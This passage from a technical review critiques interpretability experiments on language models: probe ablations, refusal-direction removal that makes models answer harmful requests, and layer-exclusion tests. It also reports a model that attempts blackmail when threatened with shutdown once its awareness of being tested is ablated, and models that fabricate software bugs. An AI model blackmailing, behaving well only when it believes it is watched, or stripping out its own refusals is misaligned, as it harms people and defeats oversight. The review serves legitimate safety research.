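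The other model, Huginn-0125, runs a core of four layers 16 times and feeds an encoding of the original prompt back in each time. To find out whether the stream stores the content, Wang and Reid weakened that encoding partway through. At a quarter of its normal strength or less, the model's predicted next token changed for all eight prompts, even when they weakened the encoding only in the last four passes. When they replaced the encoding with that of a different prompt, the model switched to the other prompt's answer in all 30 configurations they tried. Huginn apparently keeps recomputing its answer from the encoding. Deleting the answer from the stream leaves the encoding in place, and the effect of an ablation lasts only about two passes.

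An analyst running a leave-one-layer-out check on a looped model has to define what counts as a layer. Ouro has 48 sets of layer weights and uses each set in four passes, for 192 layer applications. Leaving out one set of weights removes that layer from all four passes, while leaving out one application removes it from only one pass, and the other passes may restore its effect.

Wang and Reid also report that removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten had an effect. The same thing can happen in ordinary transformers.

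### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Researchers often train a probe, ablate the direction it found, and treat the drop in performance as a measure of how much the model depends on the information. Jiang argues that this inference usually fails because the ablation leaves the information in place.

Suppose a model writes the same yes-or-no variable $y$ into two entries of the stream, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first. Ablating that direction gives $h' = (0, y)$. The original probe now fails because the ablation removed the entry it reads, but a new probe trained on $h'$ reads $y$ from the second entry with no loss of accuracy. If later layers use the first entry, performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they use the second, performance doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model never needed $y$.

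Refitting the probe is a stricter test because it checks the experiment's assumption that the ablation removed the information. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still there, and the size of the drop does not show whether the model needed it. In 58 of 60 runs on small four-layer models, Jiang's refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy after one direction was removed.

The models had to track a running quantity. In Parity it was whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, in the permutation task it was the current order of three shuffled items, and in the bracket task it was the current depth of nesting. To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, a method from earlier work that fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance or a limit is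 reached. The cost is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

On Parity and the permutation task, removing one direction from the four-layer models reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set of directions reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by no more than 3.9%. The small effects of the single-direction ablations were therefore misleading.

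The larger ablation also has limits. In pretrained models with 768-dimensional streams, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions, a third of the stream. Removing that many random directions reduced Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy on the bracket task by 42%. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. In one run on Parity, a refitted probe was close to chance after 23 directions were removed, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The model may have kept the information in a non-linear form, or it may not have needed that information at that layer.

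### Comparing with random directions

Removing any direction can damage a model, so an ablation needs a control that removes the same number of arbitrary directions at the same layer. Jiang ran this comparison at every layer of three pretrained models after fine-tuning them on the tasks. One of the three, Mamba, has a residual stream even though it is not a transformer. A probe that separates $K$ classes has up to $K - 1$ independent directions, and the ablation removed all of them. The table counts blocks from 1.

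| Task and model | Blocks where the probe's directions did no more damage than random ones | First block with three times the random damage | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 10 of 12 | 11th | 3.6% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 22 of 24 | 22nd | 0.2% |
| Permutations, Pythia-160M | 10 of 12 | 11th | 4.2% |
| Permutations, Mamba-130M | 20 of 24 | 22nd | 2.1% |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 0 of 12 | 2nd | 46.4% |
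| Brackets, Pythia-410M | 2 of 24 | 3rd | 35.8% |
| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 5 of 24 | 14th | 54.0% |

On Parity and the permutation task, the probe's directions mattered more than random ones only in the last two or three blocks. This is probably because fine-tuning gave each model an output matrix for the same labels that the probe predicts, so near the end of the stack the probe's directions resemble those the output matrix uses. An analyst who left those blocks out would have found no specific effect. Even the largest drops were small. But since the refitted probes had recovered, the lack of an effect in earlier blocks does not show that the model did not use the information there.

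The bracket task showed the opposite pattern. When Jiang removed a single direction from Mamba, the damage peaked at 46% in the 20th of 24 blocks and fell to 0.7% in the last, where the probe was most accurate. In Pythia-160M, the damage peaked at 30% in the 8th of 12 blocks and was 19% in the last. These peaks are averages over four fine-tuning runs with standard deviations of about 20 points, so their exact size is uncertain, but the method clearly doesn't always produce a peak at the last layer.

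A random direction can be an unfair control if the stream hardly varies along it. Jiang therefore also compared the probe's direction with random ones that carried about the same variance, and removing those did almost no damage either. For Mamba on Parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than an average random one. Removing it changed the activations very little, so the near-zero effect is not evidence either way about whether the model uses the information.

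Activation patching needs a different precaution at the last layer. When Jiang copied Mamba's final-block output at the answer position from one run into another, the second run's prediction matched the first's exactly. This would happen in any model, because only the normalisation and the output matrix come after the final block. Copying the state one block earlier still restored 97.5% of the logit difference on Parity. That result is somewhat informative, because the remaining block could have brought in conflicting content from other positions.

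### Removing features near the output

The effect of ablating a single sparse autoencoder feature also changes with depth, and whether it grows or shrinks depends on where the researcher measures it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features associated with one particular word. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and recorded the change in that word's logit. As a control, they removed random features of similar strength from the same dictionary (the set of features that one autoencoder has learned). Removing the word's own feature did significantly more damage in 178 of the 208 layers tested, counting layers separately for each combination of model and dictionary.

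In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 times as much on average as in the first quarter with one dictionary, and 30 times as much with another. In Gemma-3-1B the ratios were only about 4 and 3. Much of this growth could follow from how Cho and colleagues selected the features. They chose those that pointed most distinctly towards one word's embedding, and Gemma models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so subtracting such a feature near the output lowers that word's logit almost by definition. As a control, they compared the features with others that had similar alignment to the embedding, and subtracting the selected features still did significantly more damage in eight of nine tests. This supports the claim that the features matter, but not that they matter more in late layers.

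Early ablations, however, caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed. This comparison has the reverse problem. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has roughly seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the total is the sum of the disruption in every later layer, the number of later layers alone would account for most of the difference. Dividing the total by that number would make the comparison fairer.

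The number of layers that appear to matter also depends on the dictionary. In Gemma-3-1B, one dictionary's features had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers, and another's in 18 of 25. With the dictionaries for two Llama-based models, the word usually kept a similar rank when the researchers read the same layer again after the ablation. Other features in the layer must already have carried the word. Self-repair cannot explain the result, because no later component had run at that point.

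### Effects on later tokens

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, removed single features from Gemma-2-2B at one token position and measured how much the model's predictions changed there and three tokens later. The table gives the ratio of the later change to the immediate one for 300 features at each depth. The last column gives the rank correlation between the size of a feature's immediate effect and its alignment with the unembedding. This alignment measures how strongly the feature would shift the relative scores of words if it reached the output unchanged.

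| Layer ablated | Blocks remaining | Change three tokens later, relative to immediate change | Correlation of effect with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.384 | 0.358 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.360 | 0.339 |
| 19 | 6 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.145 |

The effect on later tokens nearly disappears close to the output, because after layer 24 only one block of attention remains to carry a change to other positions. But the decline isn't proportional to the number of remaining blocks. Noël predicted a particular curve and two thresholds in advance, and all three predictions failed. The only remaining finding is that the ratios fall in order.

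Noël warns that the ratios don't show that late features act mainly by writing directly to the vocabulary. The ratios describe how far an effect spreads between tokens, and a feature could influence its own token through the remaining block without affecting later ones. The correlations are evidence against this kind of direct writing. Alignment with the unembedding ought to predict a feature's effect best near the output, where few layers intervene, but it predicted the effect much better at layers 5 and 12 than at layers 19 and 24. Noël ruled out the explanation that alignment varies less in deep layers, and leaves the result unexplained. The result is a reason not to assume that a late feature with a large effect writes directly to the vocabulary.

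These ratios also apply only to ablations at a single position. Removing a direction at every token, as studies of refusal commonly do, directly changes each later prediction, even if the direction is removed only at the last layer.

Noël's main finding is that the choice of that position strongly affects the measured effect. Researchers often measure a feature at the token where it is most active, but that token can differ between dictionaries. For pairs of published dictionaries trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, matching features peaked at the same token only 30 to 48% of the time. In a test with six specially trained dictionaries, the position accounted for 67% of the variance in measured effects, more than the feature and the dictionary together. Each layer normally has its own dictionary, so a layer sweep that measures features at their peaks probably changes the token along with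 the layer. Measuring every layer at the same tokens would avoid this problem. Cho and colleagues avoided it by averaging over all the positions where a feature was active, although Noël lists their paper among five that do not report the position.

The size of the removed activation can matter just as much. When Noël compared the rarest features of a trained dictionary with those of an untrained one, the trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones. Dividing each effect by the size of the change to the stream raised that ratio to 1.69. Since activations and streams both tend to grow with depth, comparisons between layers should also report the size of the intervention.

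### Picking a layer after the sweep

A sweep of interventions gives the researcher many chances to find an effect, just as a sweep of probes does. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether Mistral-7B uses its internal representation of demographic groups when it predicts how they would answer survey questions. Robbani ran the model on a prompt describing a member of one group, replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in one layer with those from a run describing a member of another group, and checked whether the predicted answers moved towards the second group's real ones. Robbani repeated this at each of the 32 layers for six kinds of group, such as combinations of age and political party, using 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair.

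When the 240 results were treated as independent, the best layer was significant for four of the six kinds of group. But the 20 questions for a pair share the same two descriptions, so Robbani based the main test on the 12 pairs. The test reverses the signs of the pairs' effects in all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations and records the strongest result across the 32 layers each time, to measure how often chance alone matches the best real layer. None of the six best layers passed. The closest, layer 11 for groups defined by race and political ideology, had a p-value of 0.066.

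Robbani had also singled out layer 11 before the sweep because one of its attention heads represented the groups most faithfully. When that layer was tested alone, the same effect had a p-value of 0.002, which remained significant after correction for the 12 tests of this kind. The same data from layer 11 gave an inconclusive result in the sweep, so the difference came only from choosing the layer in advance.

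The five other null results do not show that the model ignores group identity. Replacing the whole description in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their total error, so a patch at one layer could have only a small effect. Robbani also notes that several layers may carry the identity at once, in which case the unpatched layers would keep supplying the original group. Patching several layers in the same run would test this.

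## Layer-exclusion tests of the refusal direction

Claims about refusal have been tested across layers more fully than most safety claims. Researchers have removed refusal directions at one layer, at every layer and, in one experiment, at every layer except the one that seemed to matter most. Excluding that layer from the removal made almost no difference. The experimenter concluded that refusal is spread across many layers, but the same result would be likely even if it were not.

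### Where the direction comes from and where it acts

Arditi and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the physical benefits of yoga. On this evidence, they called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

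"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" removed the direction at every layer but estimated it at only one layer per model. That layer was 78% of the way through Qwen 72B, and within the Llama-2 family it was 44% of the way through the 7B model, 65% through the 13B and 26% through the 70B. These figures are a poor guide to where refusal happens, because the selection favored directions that worked well when removed at every layer. A layer can supply such a direction because its activations separate harmful from harmless requests cleanly, even if earlier layers produced that separation.

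The evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal is also weaker than the evidence that it is sufficient. On another benchmark, the Llama-2 models with the direction removed gave harmful answers to only 4 to 23% of requests when run with their default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The rate was far higher without that prompt, so something besides the direction can keep these models from answering.

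A test that did not edit the model provides some support. In the smallest Qwen model, a text suffix that prevented refusals also suppressed the direction, while random suffixes of the same length left it strong. The test used only one refusal-preventing suffix and one model. Arditi and colleagues describe the whole study as an existence proof and add that the direction may represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

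### Leaving out layer 12

A 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, repeated the original ablation and added a layer-exclusion test. The experimenter calculated a difference in means at every layer, using 297 harmful prompts that the model had refused and 297 harmless ones. The experimenter then ablated one layer at a time and found that layer 12 was the most effective at turning refusals into answers. Arditi and colleagues had also taken their direction for Llama-3 8B from layer 12.

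The experimenter compared three ablations on 100 harmful prompts:

| Direction removed | Where | Answers without a refusal | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction | Every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | Every layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction | Every layer except 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The influence of layer 12, which is the difference between the last two rows, is −1 percentage point on the rate and −0.02 on the score. The experimenter concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary, although layer 12's direction works unusually well at other layers.

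The refusal score is calculated from the model's logits. If it follows Arditi and colleagues' definition, it is the log-odds that the answer opens with a typical refusal token, so −3.67 corresponds to a probability of about 2.5%, and the other two scores to about 27%. This would explain why the ablations differed so much in score but so little in behaviour. The experimenter always took the model's most probable next token, and when a refusal token has a probability of 27%, another token is often more probable.

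The rates come from keyword matching. The experimenter read the answers that the keyword list had flagged and found that they were compliant. One contained the phrase "cannot be overstated", and another used the word "illegally" while answering the question. The corrected rate was 100% for both layer 12's direction and the per-layer directions. Because every result was at or near the maximum, the test could not have shown a moderate weakening of the ablation. The score had more room to change and hardly did, but the comparison covers only one model and one omitted layer.

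The weaker score for the per-layer directions also needs explaining, because that ablation can remove up to 32 different directions instead of one. Perhaps the directions at some layers are noisy, or the signal rotates between layers and each erasure misses part of it. In either case, the result would depend partly on how well the experimenter estimated the directions.

### Redundancy or persistence

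Layer 12 should have near-zero influence even without any redundancy, because later erasures remove most of the signal that the skipped erasure leaves in the residual stream. For example, if the directions at layers 12 and 13 had a cosine similarity of 0.95, less than 10% of the signal along layer 12's direction would remain after the erasure at layer 13.

The erasures before layer 12 remove most of the refusal signal that earlier layers have built up, so skipping the erasure at layer 12 lets through mainly what the model has written since the previous erasure. This tests whether one layer's contribution, present only briefly, is enough to bring refusal back. Refusal did not return, which could mean that layer 12 writes no refusal signal, that it writes only part of what refusal needs, or that it writes nearly all of the signal but the next erasure removes it before later layers can use it.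 In the last case, layer 12 would be close to indispensable in the normal model.

In the simplest form of redundancy, an OR gate, any one layer's signal is enough to cause a refusal. Sparing layer 12 should then have restored refusals, unless erasure at a later layer removed its signal. The redundancy explanation therefore also depends on persistence, so the lack of change does not favour it over the alternative.

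The number of answers that changed at each layer in the experimenter's initial sweep is better evidence about redundancy than the skip-layer test. The sweep erased the direction at layer 12 only, so every later layer could write the signal again. If many later layers could each produce a refusal independently, this single erasure should have changed few answers. The sweep still doesn't isolate layer 12's own contribution, because erasing the direction there also removes everything that earlier layers had written along it.

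To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could control which layers write along a fixed direction, without erasing it from the stream afterwards:

| Run | Prediction if layer 12 writes most of the signal | Prediction if several layers can each supply enough |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent only layer 12 from writing the signal | Refusals fall sharply | Refusals mostly remain |
| Let only layer 12 write the signal | Refusals return | Refusals return if layer 12 is one of those layers |
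| Let only one other layer write it, trying each in turn | Refusals stay rare | Refusals return for several different layers |

The middle run cannot distinguish the explanations without the last run. Self-repair could also make the first run's results harder to interpret. Reporting the continuous score alongside judgements of complete answers would help when results are near the maximum.

All three ablations included the last layer, so none of them tested whether the effect comes mainly from blocking refusal words. Leaving out the last layer, and then the last several together, would be a more informative test of whether the direction represents harm than leaving out layer 12.

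### Dormant features in the same model

Separate evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has some backup for refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched that model and the smaller Gemma-2-2B-IT for sets of sparse autoencoder features whose removal turned a refusal into a harmful answer. They found 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. When the researchers left the inactive features out of the ablation, its success rate fell from 70% to 43% of 861 harmful prompts in Llama and from 33% to 12% in Gemma, even though removing an inactive feature should have no effect. They concluded that removing the active features causes some of the inactive ones to become active and compensate. Removing the same number of random active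 features changed the outcome on no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma, so general damage probably doesn't explain the main effect.

The role of the dormant features is less clear. In Llama, 74% of them became active on chat-format tokens, and almost all of these fired on the marker that opens every text. Activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so activity on the opening marker must be a reaction to the ablation and cannot depend on whether the request that follows is harmful. Later tokens can attend to that marker, so such a feature could still affect refusal, but it is not a second detector of dangerous requests.

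These results make redundancy more plausible in the model used for the skip-layer test. However, they point to dormant backups rather than several layers each writing a sufficient signal in a normal run, and omitting one layer from a full ablation would not reliably detect either kind of redundancy. The list of features is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues note that earlier work found only about 30% of features overlap between sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points.

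### Transplanting weights into an untrained model

Researchers can look for the layers involved in refusal by removing a signal from a model that refuses, or by adding parts of such a model to one that seldom refuses. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took the second approach in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, using a 28-layer pair of models based on Qwen and a 32-layer pair based on Llama 3.1. In each pair, only one model had received safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from that model into the other and counted refusals on harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused.

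In the larger check, on 100 prompts with the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and copying all the attention weights produced 8. Copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts. Within the MLPs, the best single block of four layers was 8 to 11, counting from zero. A greedy search, which adds the most helpful block at each step, chose this block first for both pairs on all three benchmarks.

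Two of the six first choices came from ties, so the agreement among them is weaker than it looks. On one benchmark, no block alone produced any refusals for the Llama pair, and five of the seven blocks produced three each for the Qwen pair. The researchers broke ties by counting other safe answers. In the larger check, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 produced 11, a difference too small to rank them with confidence. Thirteen is also far below 61, so layers 8 to 11 cannot account for refusal on their own.

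In the Llama pair, the blocks depended strongly on each other. On a benchmark of 30 prompts, the eight blocks produced three refusals in total when tested separately and 21 when tested together. This resembles an AND gate and fits poorly with the idea that any one of several layers is enough to produce refusals.

The last step of each greedy search is also a leave-one-block-out test, because it compares the complete set with a set that lacks only the block chosen last. For the Llama pair on that benchmark, the last choice was layers 20 to 23, and leaving them out cut refusals from 21 to 12. On another benchmark, leaving them out cut refusals from 17 to 12. The search had therefore ranked a block as least useful even though removing it from the complete set reduced refusals. In the larger check on the Qwen pair, by contrast, leaving out layers 0 to 3 raised refusals from 61 to 64. A block's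 rank in a greedy search therefore can't replace a leave-one-block-out test.

The location fits the earlier experiments on Llama. Arditi and colleagues measured the residual stream at the start of each layer and counted layers from zero, so their layer 12 in Llama-3 8B is the point just after layers 8 to 11 have written to the stream. The match may be a coincidence, particularly since layers 8 to 11 had so little effect on their own in the Llama pair. If it isn't, the direction would work best at the layer where the signal has become readable, just above the layers that help to produce it.

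### Deciding to refuse and wording the refusal

A layer may affect how a model refuses without affecting whether it refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* distinguished these effects in Gemma-2-9B-IT by removing features associated with harmful content at three layers. A language model then rated each answer's compliance from 0 to 5. On harmful prompts, removing the features raised compliance by 0.05 points at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31.

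The effect at layer 20 was specific, since the same features had almost no influence on refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. At layer 31, the removal that turned refusals into third-person warnings also raised compliance on those questions by 0.65 points. The study suggests that layer 31 deals more with the language of refusal than with the category of request. The size of the increase is very uncertain, because each category had at most 20 prompts and the confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 1.35.

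Layer 31 is about three quarters of the way through the model, so the 80% depth cutoff that Arditi and colleagues used would have allowed it. A stricter cutoff would not solve the problem either, because information about wording is present in earlier layers. When the researchers added the harmful-content direction at layer 20 on questions about the model itself, the model mostly kept refusing, but its stated reason changed. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions of the same size.

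Tests that count refusal phrases can overstate an intervention's effect. In the same study, removing features associated with questions about the model itself reduced refusals from 100% to 35%, according to an automatic classifier. Rated compliance rose by only 0.20, with an interval that included zero, because most of the change was from formal refusals to evasive answers. A leave-one-layer-out check based on the classifier would have reported a large effect on refusal even though the model still disclosed very little.

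Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, propose that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies why. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one request that a model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. Across six models, the two refusal directions were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the layers, where their cosine similarity reached 0.70 to 0.79. Signals specific to each type of refusal became prominent in the upper layers.

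The similarity was asymmetric. A probe trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. These cosines and probe scores are only readouts, but the proposed order can still guide the design of a layer check. If the order is right, excluding late layers should mostly affect the form and stated grounds of a refusal, and excluding earlier layers should affect whether the model refuses.

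### Several directions and a shared effect

Even if removing one direction from every layer stops most refusals, other directions may have the same effect. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for them. Adding a direction had to steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing answers to harmless requests.

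They found whole regions of suitable directions, which they call concept cones. With two unit directions $\hat b_1$ and $\hat b_2$ at right angles, the cone contains every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 \hat b_1 + \lambda_2 \hat b_2, \qquad \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0,$$

apart from zero, so it includes everything between the two. Their directions also had fewer side effects than differences in means. For Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference in means lowered the score on TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8, and removing their direction lowered it to 56.7.

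Two orthogonal directions can still depend on each other, because removing the first at one layer may change what later layers write along the second. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected across layers, and they still found several directions that control refusal. In a per-layer ablation, then, low cosine similarity between directions from different layers does not establish that each layer has its own mechanism.

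The cones should be interpreted with caution because the researchers generated the example answers and refusals for their search by intervening on the original difference-in-means direction. They were therefore searching for other ways to produce the same behaviour. Their results show that many directions can control refusal, but the model need not use all of them in an ordinary run.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 reasons for refusing, including hate speech, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. At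 the strengths reported for Gemma 2, every direction produced refusals on at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones, which left little room for their refusal rates to differ.

On a common set of harmful prompts that Gemma 2 normally refused, removing a direction estimated from a single category of request changed at most 14% of refusals into answers. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories changed 81%. In Llama 3 the corresponding figures were 39% and 70%, while in Qwen one category's direction reached 74%, compared with 87% for the mixture. The categories evidently share a component, since removing one mixed direction affects so many refusals, but a direction estimated from a single category can miss most of that component.

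The same non-uniqueness appears in the weights. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set small groups of weight rows to zero to make instruction-tuned models refuse requests about hate and crime. Two methods for ranking the rows chose largely different ones, and both sets worked. Zeroing the same number of random rows in each of those layers left refusals near their original level, so knowing which layers an edit touches is not enough to predict its effect. Eswar and colleagues note that they tested whether a set of rows is sufficient, not whether it is necessary or unique.

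### Which claims survive

The claim that a usable refusal direction exists is well supported. Arditi and colleagues showed it in 13 models, and in the 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding layer 12's direction made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless prompts, none of which it had truly refused before. The direction would remain usable even if a fuller check found that much of its effect came from output words, but its interpretation would change. "A direction" is more accurate than "the direction" because other directions also work.

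These experiments don't establish that any single layer is necessary for refusal. The skip-layer test doesn't rule out a necessary layer either, because the later erasures could hide a layer's contribution even if refusal depended on it. The transplants make layers 8 to 11 a reasonable place to look for one in models of this size, but refusals also fell in the transplants when other layers were missing. To show that layer 12 is dispensable, a researcher would have to stop it from contributing without intervening on the rest of the model.

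The claim that refusal has a single mechanism is the least well supported, because the poor transfer between categories and the dormant features are both hard to reconcile with one mechanism that handles every refusal in the same way. A narrower version remains plausible, in which different kinds of refusal share a component while other components supply the reason, the wording or a backup. Removing a shared direction at every layer can stop most refusals under either account, so the original ablation cannot distinguish between them.

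## Claims that features or evaluation awareness mediate safety behaviour

If researchers change a feature and the model's behaviour changes, they have shown that the feature can influence the behaviour. To call the feature a mediator, they also need to show that something in an ordinary input changes the feature, and that this change affects the behaviour. For instance, adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse to list the benefits of yoga, but a question about yoga does not normally activate that direction. Researchers also have to rule out that their intervention affected the behaviour through something other than the feature.

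### Evaluation awareness in a blackmail test

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation, and the model may behave well only because it recognises that the situation is invented. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines a scenario in which an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stated in its reasoning that this was a test. The Jacobian lens, which reads words from internal activations, also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

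Gurnee and colleagues then tried to remove this recognition. They took the words that the lens ranked in its top 20 anywhere in six versions of the scenario, and kept 28 words and word fragments that clearly referred to the scenario being artificial, such as "simulation" and "benchmark". They ablated the lens directions for these words at every token, in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which they call the workspace. They ran each version 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without.

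| Outcome | Intact model | Words ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The researchers chose the layer range using separate measurements of the lens, not by picking the layers that produced the most blackmail. They also left out the last 8% of the model's depth as a block, which makes it less likely that the ablation acted only on the next word. But they ablated the other layers together, so the result does not show which of them matter.

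The fall in stated awareness is weak evidence, because these directions by construction promote words such as "simulation". Removing them would make the model less likely to write such words even if it still recognised the test. The blackmail result is more informative. If all 360 runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated group by chance about once in 10,000 times. But the runs came from only six prompts, so even if the ablation increased blackmail on all six, a two-sided version of the sign-reversal test Robbani used could not give a p-value below 2/64, or about 0.03.

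The ablation may also have removed more than awareness of being tested. In the same paper, "fake" appeared in the readings of Claude Opus 4.6 when it was about to invent a software bug and present it as real. Ablating "fake" and "sham" could therefore weaken a model's recognition of its own dishonesty, which might also make blackmail more likely. Ablating only words such as "benchmark" and "simulation" would help separate the two explanations. The comparison is with the intact model, so it does not control for general disruption. Ablating 28 equally active but unrelated words would measure that effect.

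In most of the ablated runs, the model still declined to blackmail and reasoned that blackmail was wrong regardless of its situation. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is only one of the causes of the good behaviour, which fits the rise in the blackmail rate from 0 to 7%.

A related experiment suppressed a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to hoaxes and April Fools' science papers. The model then called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. This again measures what the model says about being tested, so it adds little evidence that awareness affects blackmail.

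They also tested whether the lens readings respond to the input. For Opus 4.6, they measured how much probability the lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words, averaged over the workspace. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use, while keeping the task the same, lowered this score on all eleven sets of tests, and significantly on eight. A full mediation test would combine this with the ablation by rewriting the blackmail prompts, then measuring how far behaviour changed and how much of that change remained when the lens directions were held at their original values.

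### Ablating what training added

Gurnee and colleagues used a better control in an experiment on honesty. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The training never showed the model how to behave in uninterrupted tasks, but its behaviour there improved. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" also became more prominent in the lens readings after training. The researchers ablated the directions for these words in the workspace layers of both the trained and original models, using 176 words for a test about fabricated software bugs and 63 for a test about deceptive role-play. Lower scores mean more honest answers.

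| Test | Original model, intact → ablated | Trained model, intact → ablated | Gap between models, intact → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.07 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.03 |
| Deceptive role-play | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0.33 → 0.25 |

Ablating those directions removed about five sixths of the improvement on the fabrication test and had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the directions mediate the improvement.

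In the role-play test, the ablation shrank the 0.33 gap between the trained and original models by only about a quarter, because it made the trained model worse by 0.18 but also made the original model worse by 0.10. Without the original model as a control, the ablation would appear to undo 55% of the improvement. The other three quarters or so of the improvement must depend on something else, such as words missing from the list or changes that the lens can't read.

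### Does the intervention act on refusal directly?

Most experiments on evaluation awareness steer a model by adding or subtracting a vector. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) object in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* that such a vector may overlap with the model's refusal direction. For example, if the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$ and the awareness vector is $(3, 4)$, subtracting the vector also subtracts 3 units along the refusal direction, so refusals may fall even if awareness doesn't influence them.

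To study this overlap, they worked with individual MLP neurons. Each neuron $j$ adds $a_j w_j$ to the residual stream, where $a_j$ is its activation and $w_j$ is a fixed vector in the model's weights. They collected reasoning in which QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, said it was being tested, and compared each neuron's activation in the sentences where it said so with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning. They ranked the neurons in all layers together by the size of this difference relative to its spread. Then, throughout the prompt and the answer, they fixed each top neuron's activation at its average from the other sentences.

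In the main experiments, fixing 5,000 neurons cut the rate of stated awareness from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4% in every combination of model and benchmark, including those with three versions of another model, OLMo 3. Fixing the same number of random neurons in each layer had little effect. The neurons also transferred between benchmarks, so the method did not just pick up the wording of one set of prompts.

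In QwQ-32B, refusals fell as well, even in runs where the model never mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues estimate that the loss of the written statements explains only 4 to 10% of the decrease. They then repeated the intervention while protecting refusal. If fixing the neurons changes an MLP's output by $\Delta$, and $\hat r$ is the unit refusal direction, they applied only

$$\Delta' = \Delta - (\hat r \cdot \Delta)\,\hat r.$$

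The output along the refusal direction was then unchanged. Stated awareness remained low, but about half of the lost refusals came back. Some of the selected neurons therefore write towards refusal themselves. If the shares add up, which they need not do in a non-linear model, around 40 to 46% of the decrease remains unexplained.

The finding is strong evidence that the written statements have little effect on refusal, but it does not show that awareness itself has little effect. A neuron that writes towards refusal may be active because the model has recognised a test. Protecting the refusal component would then still restore refusals, even though awareness caused them. Settling this requires knowing what activates the neuron, which the protected intervention does not test.

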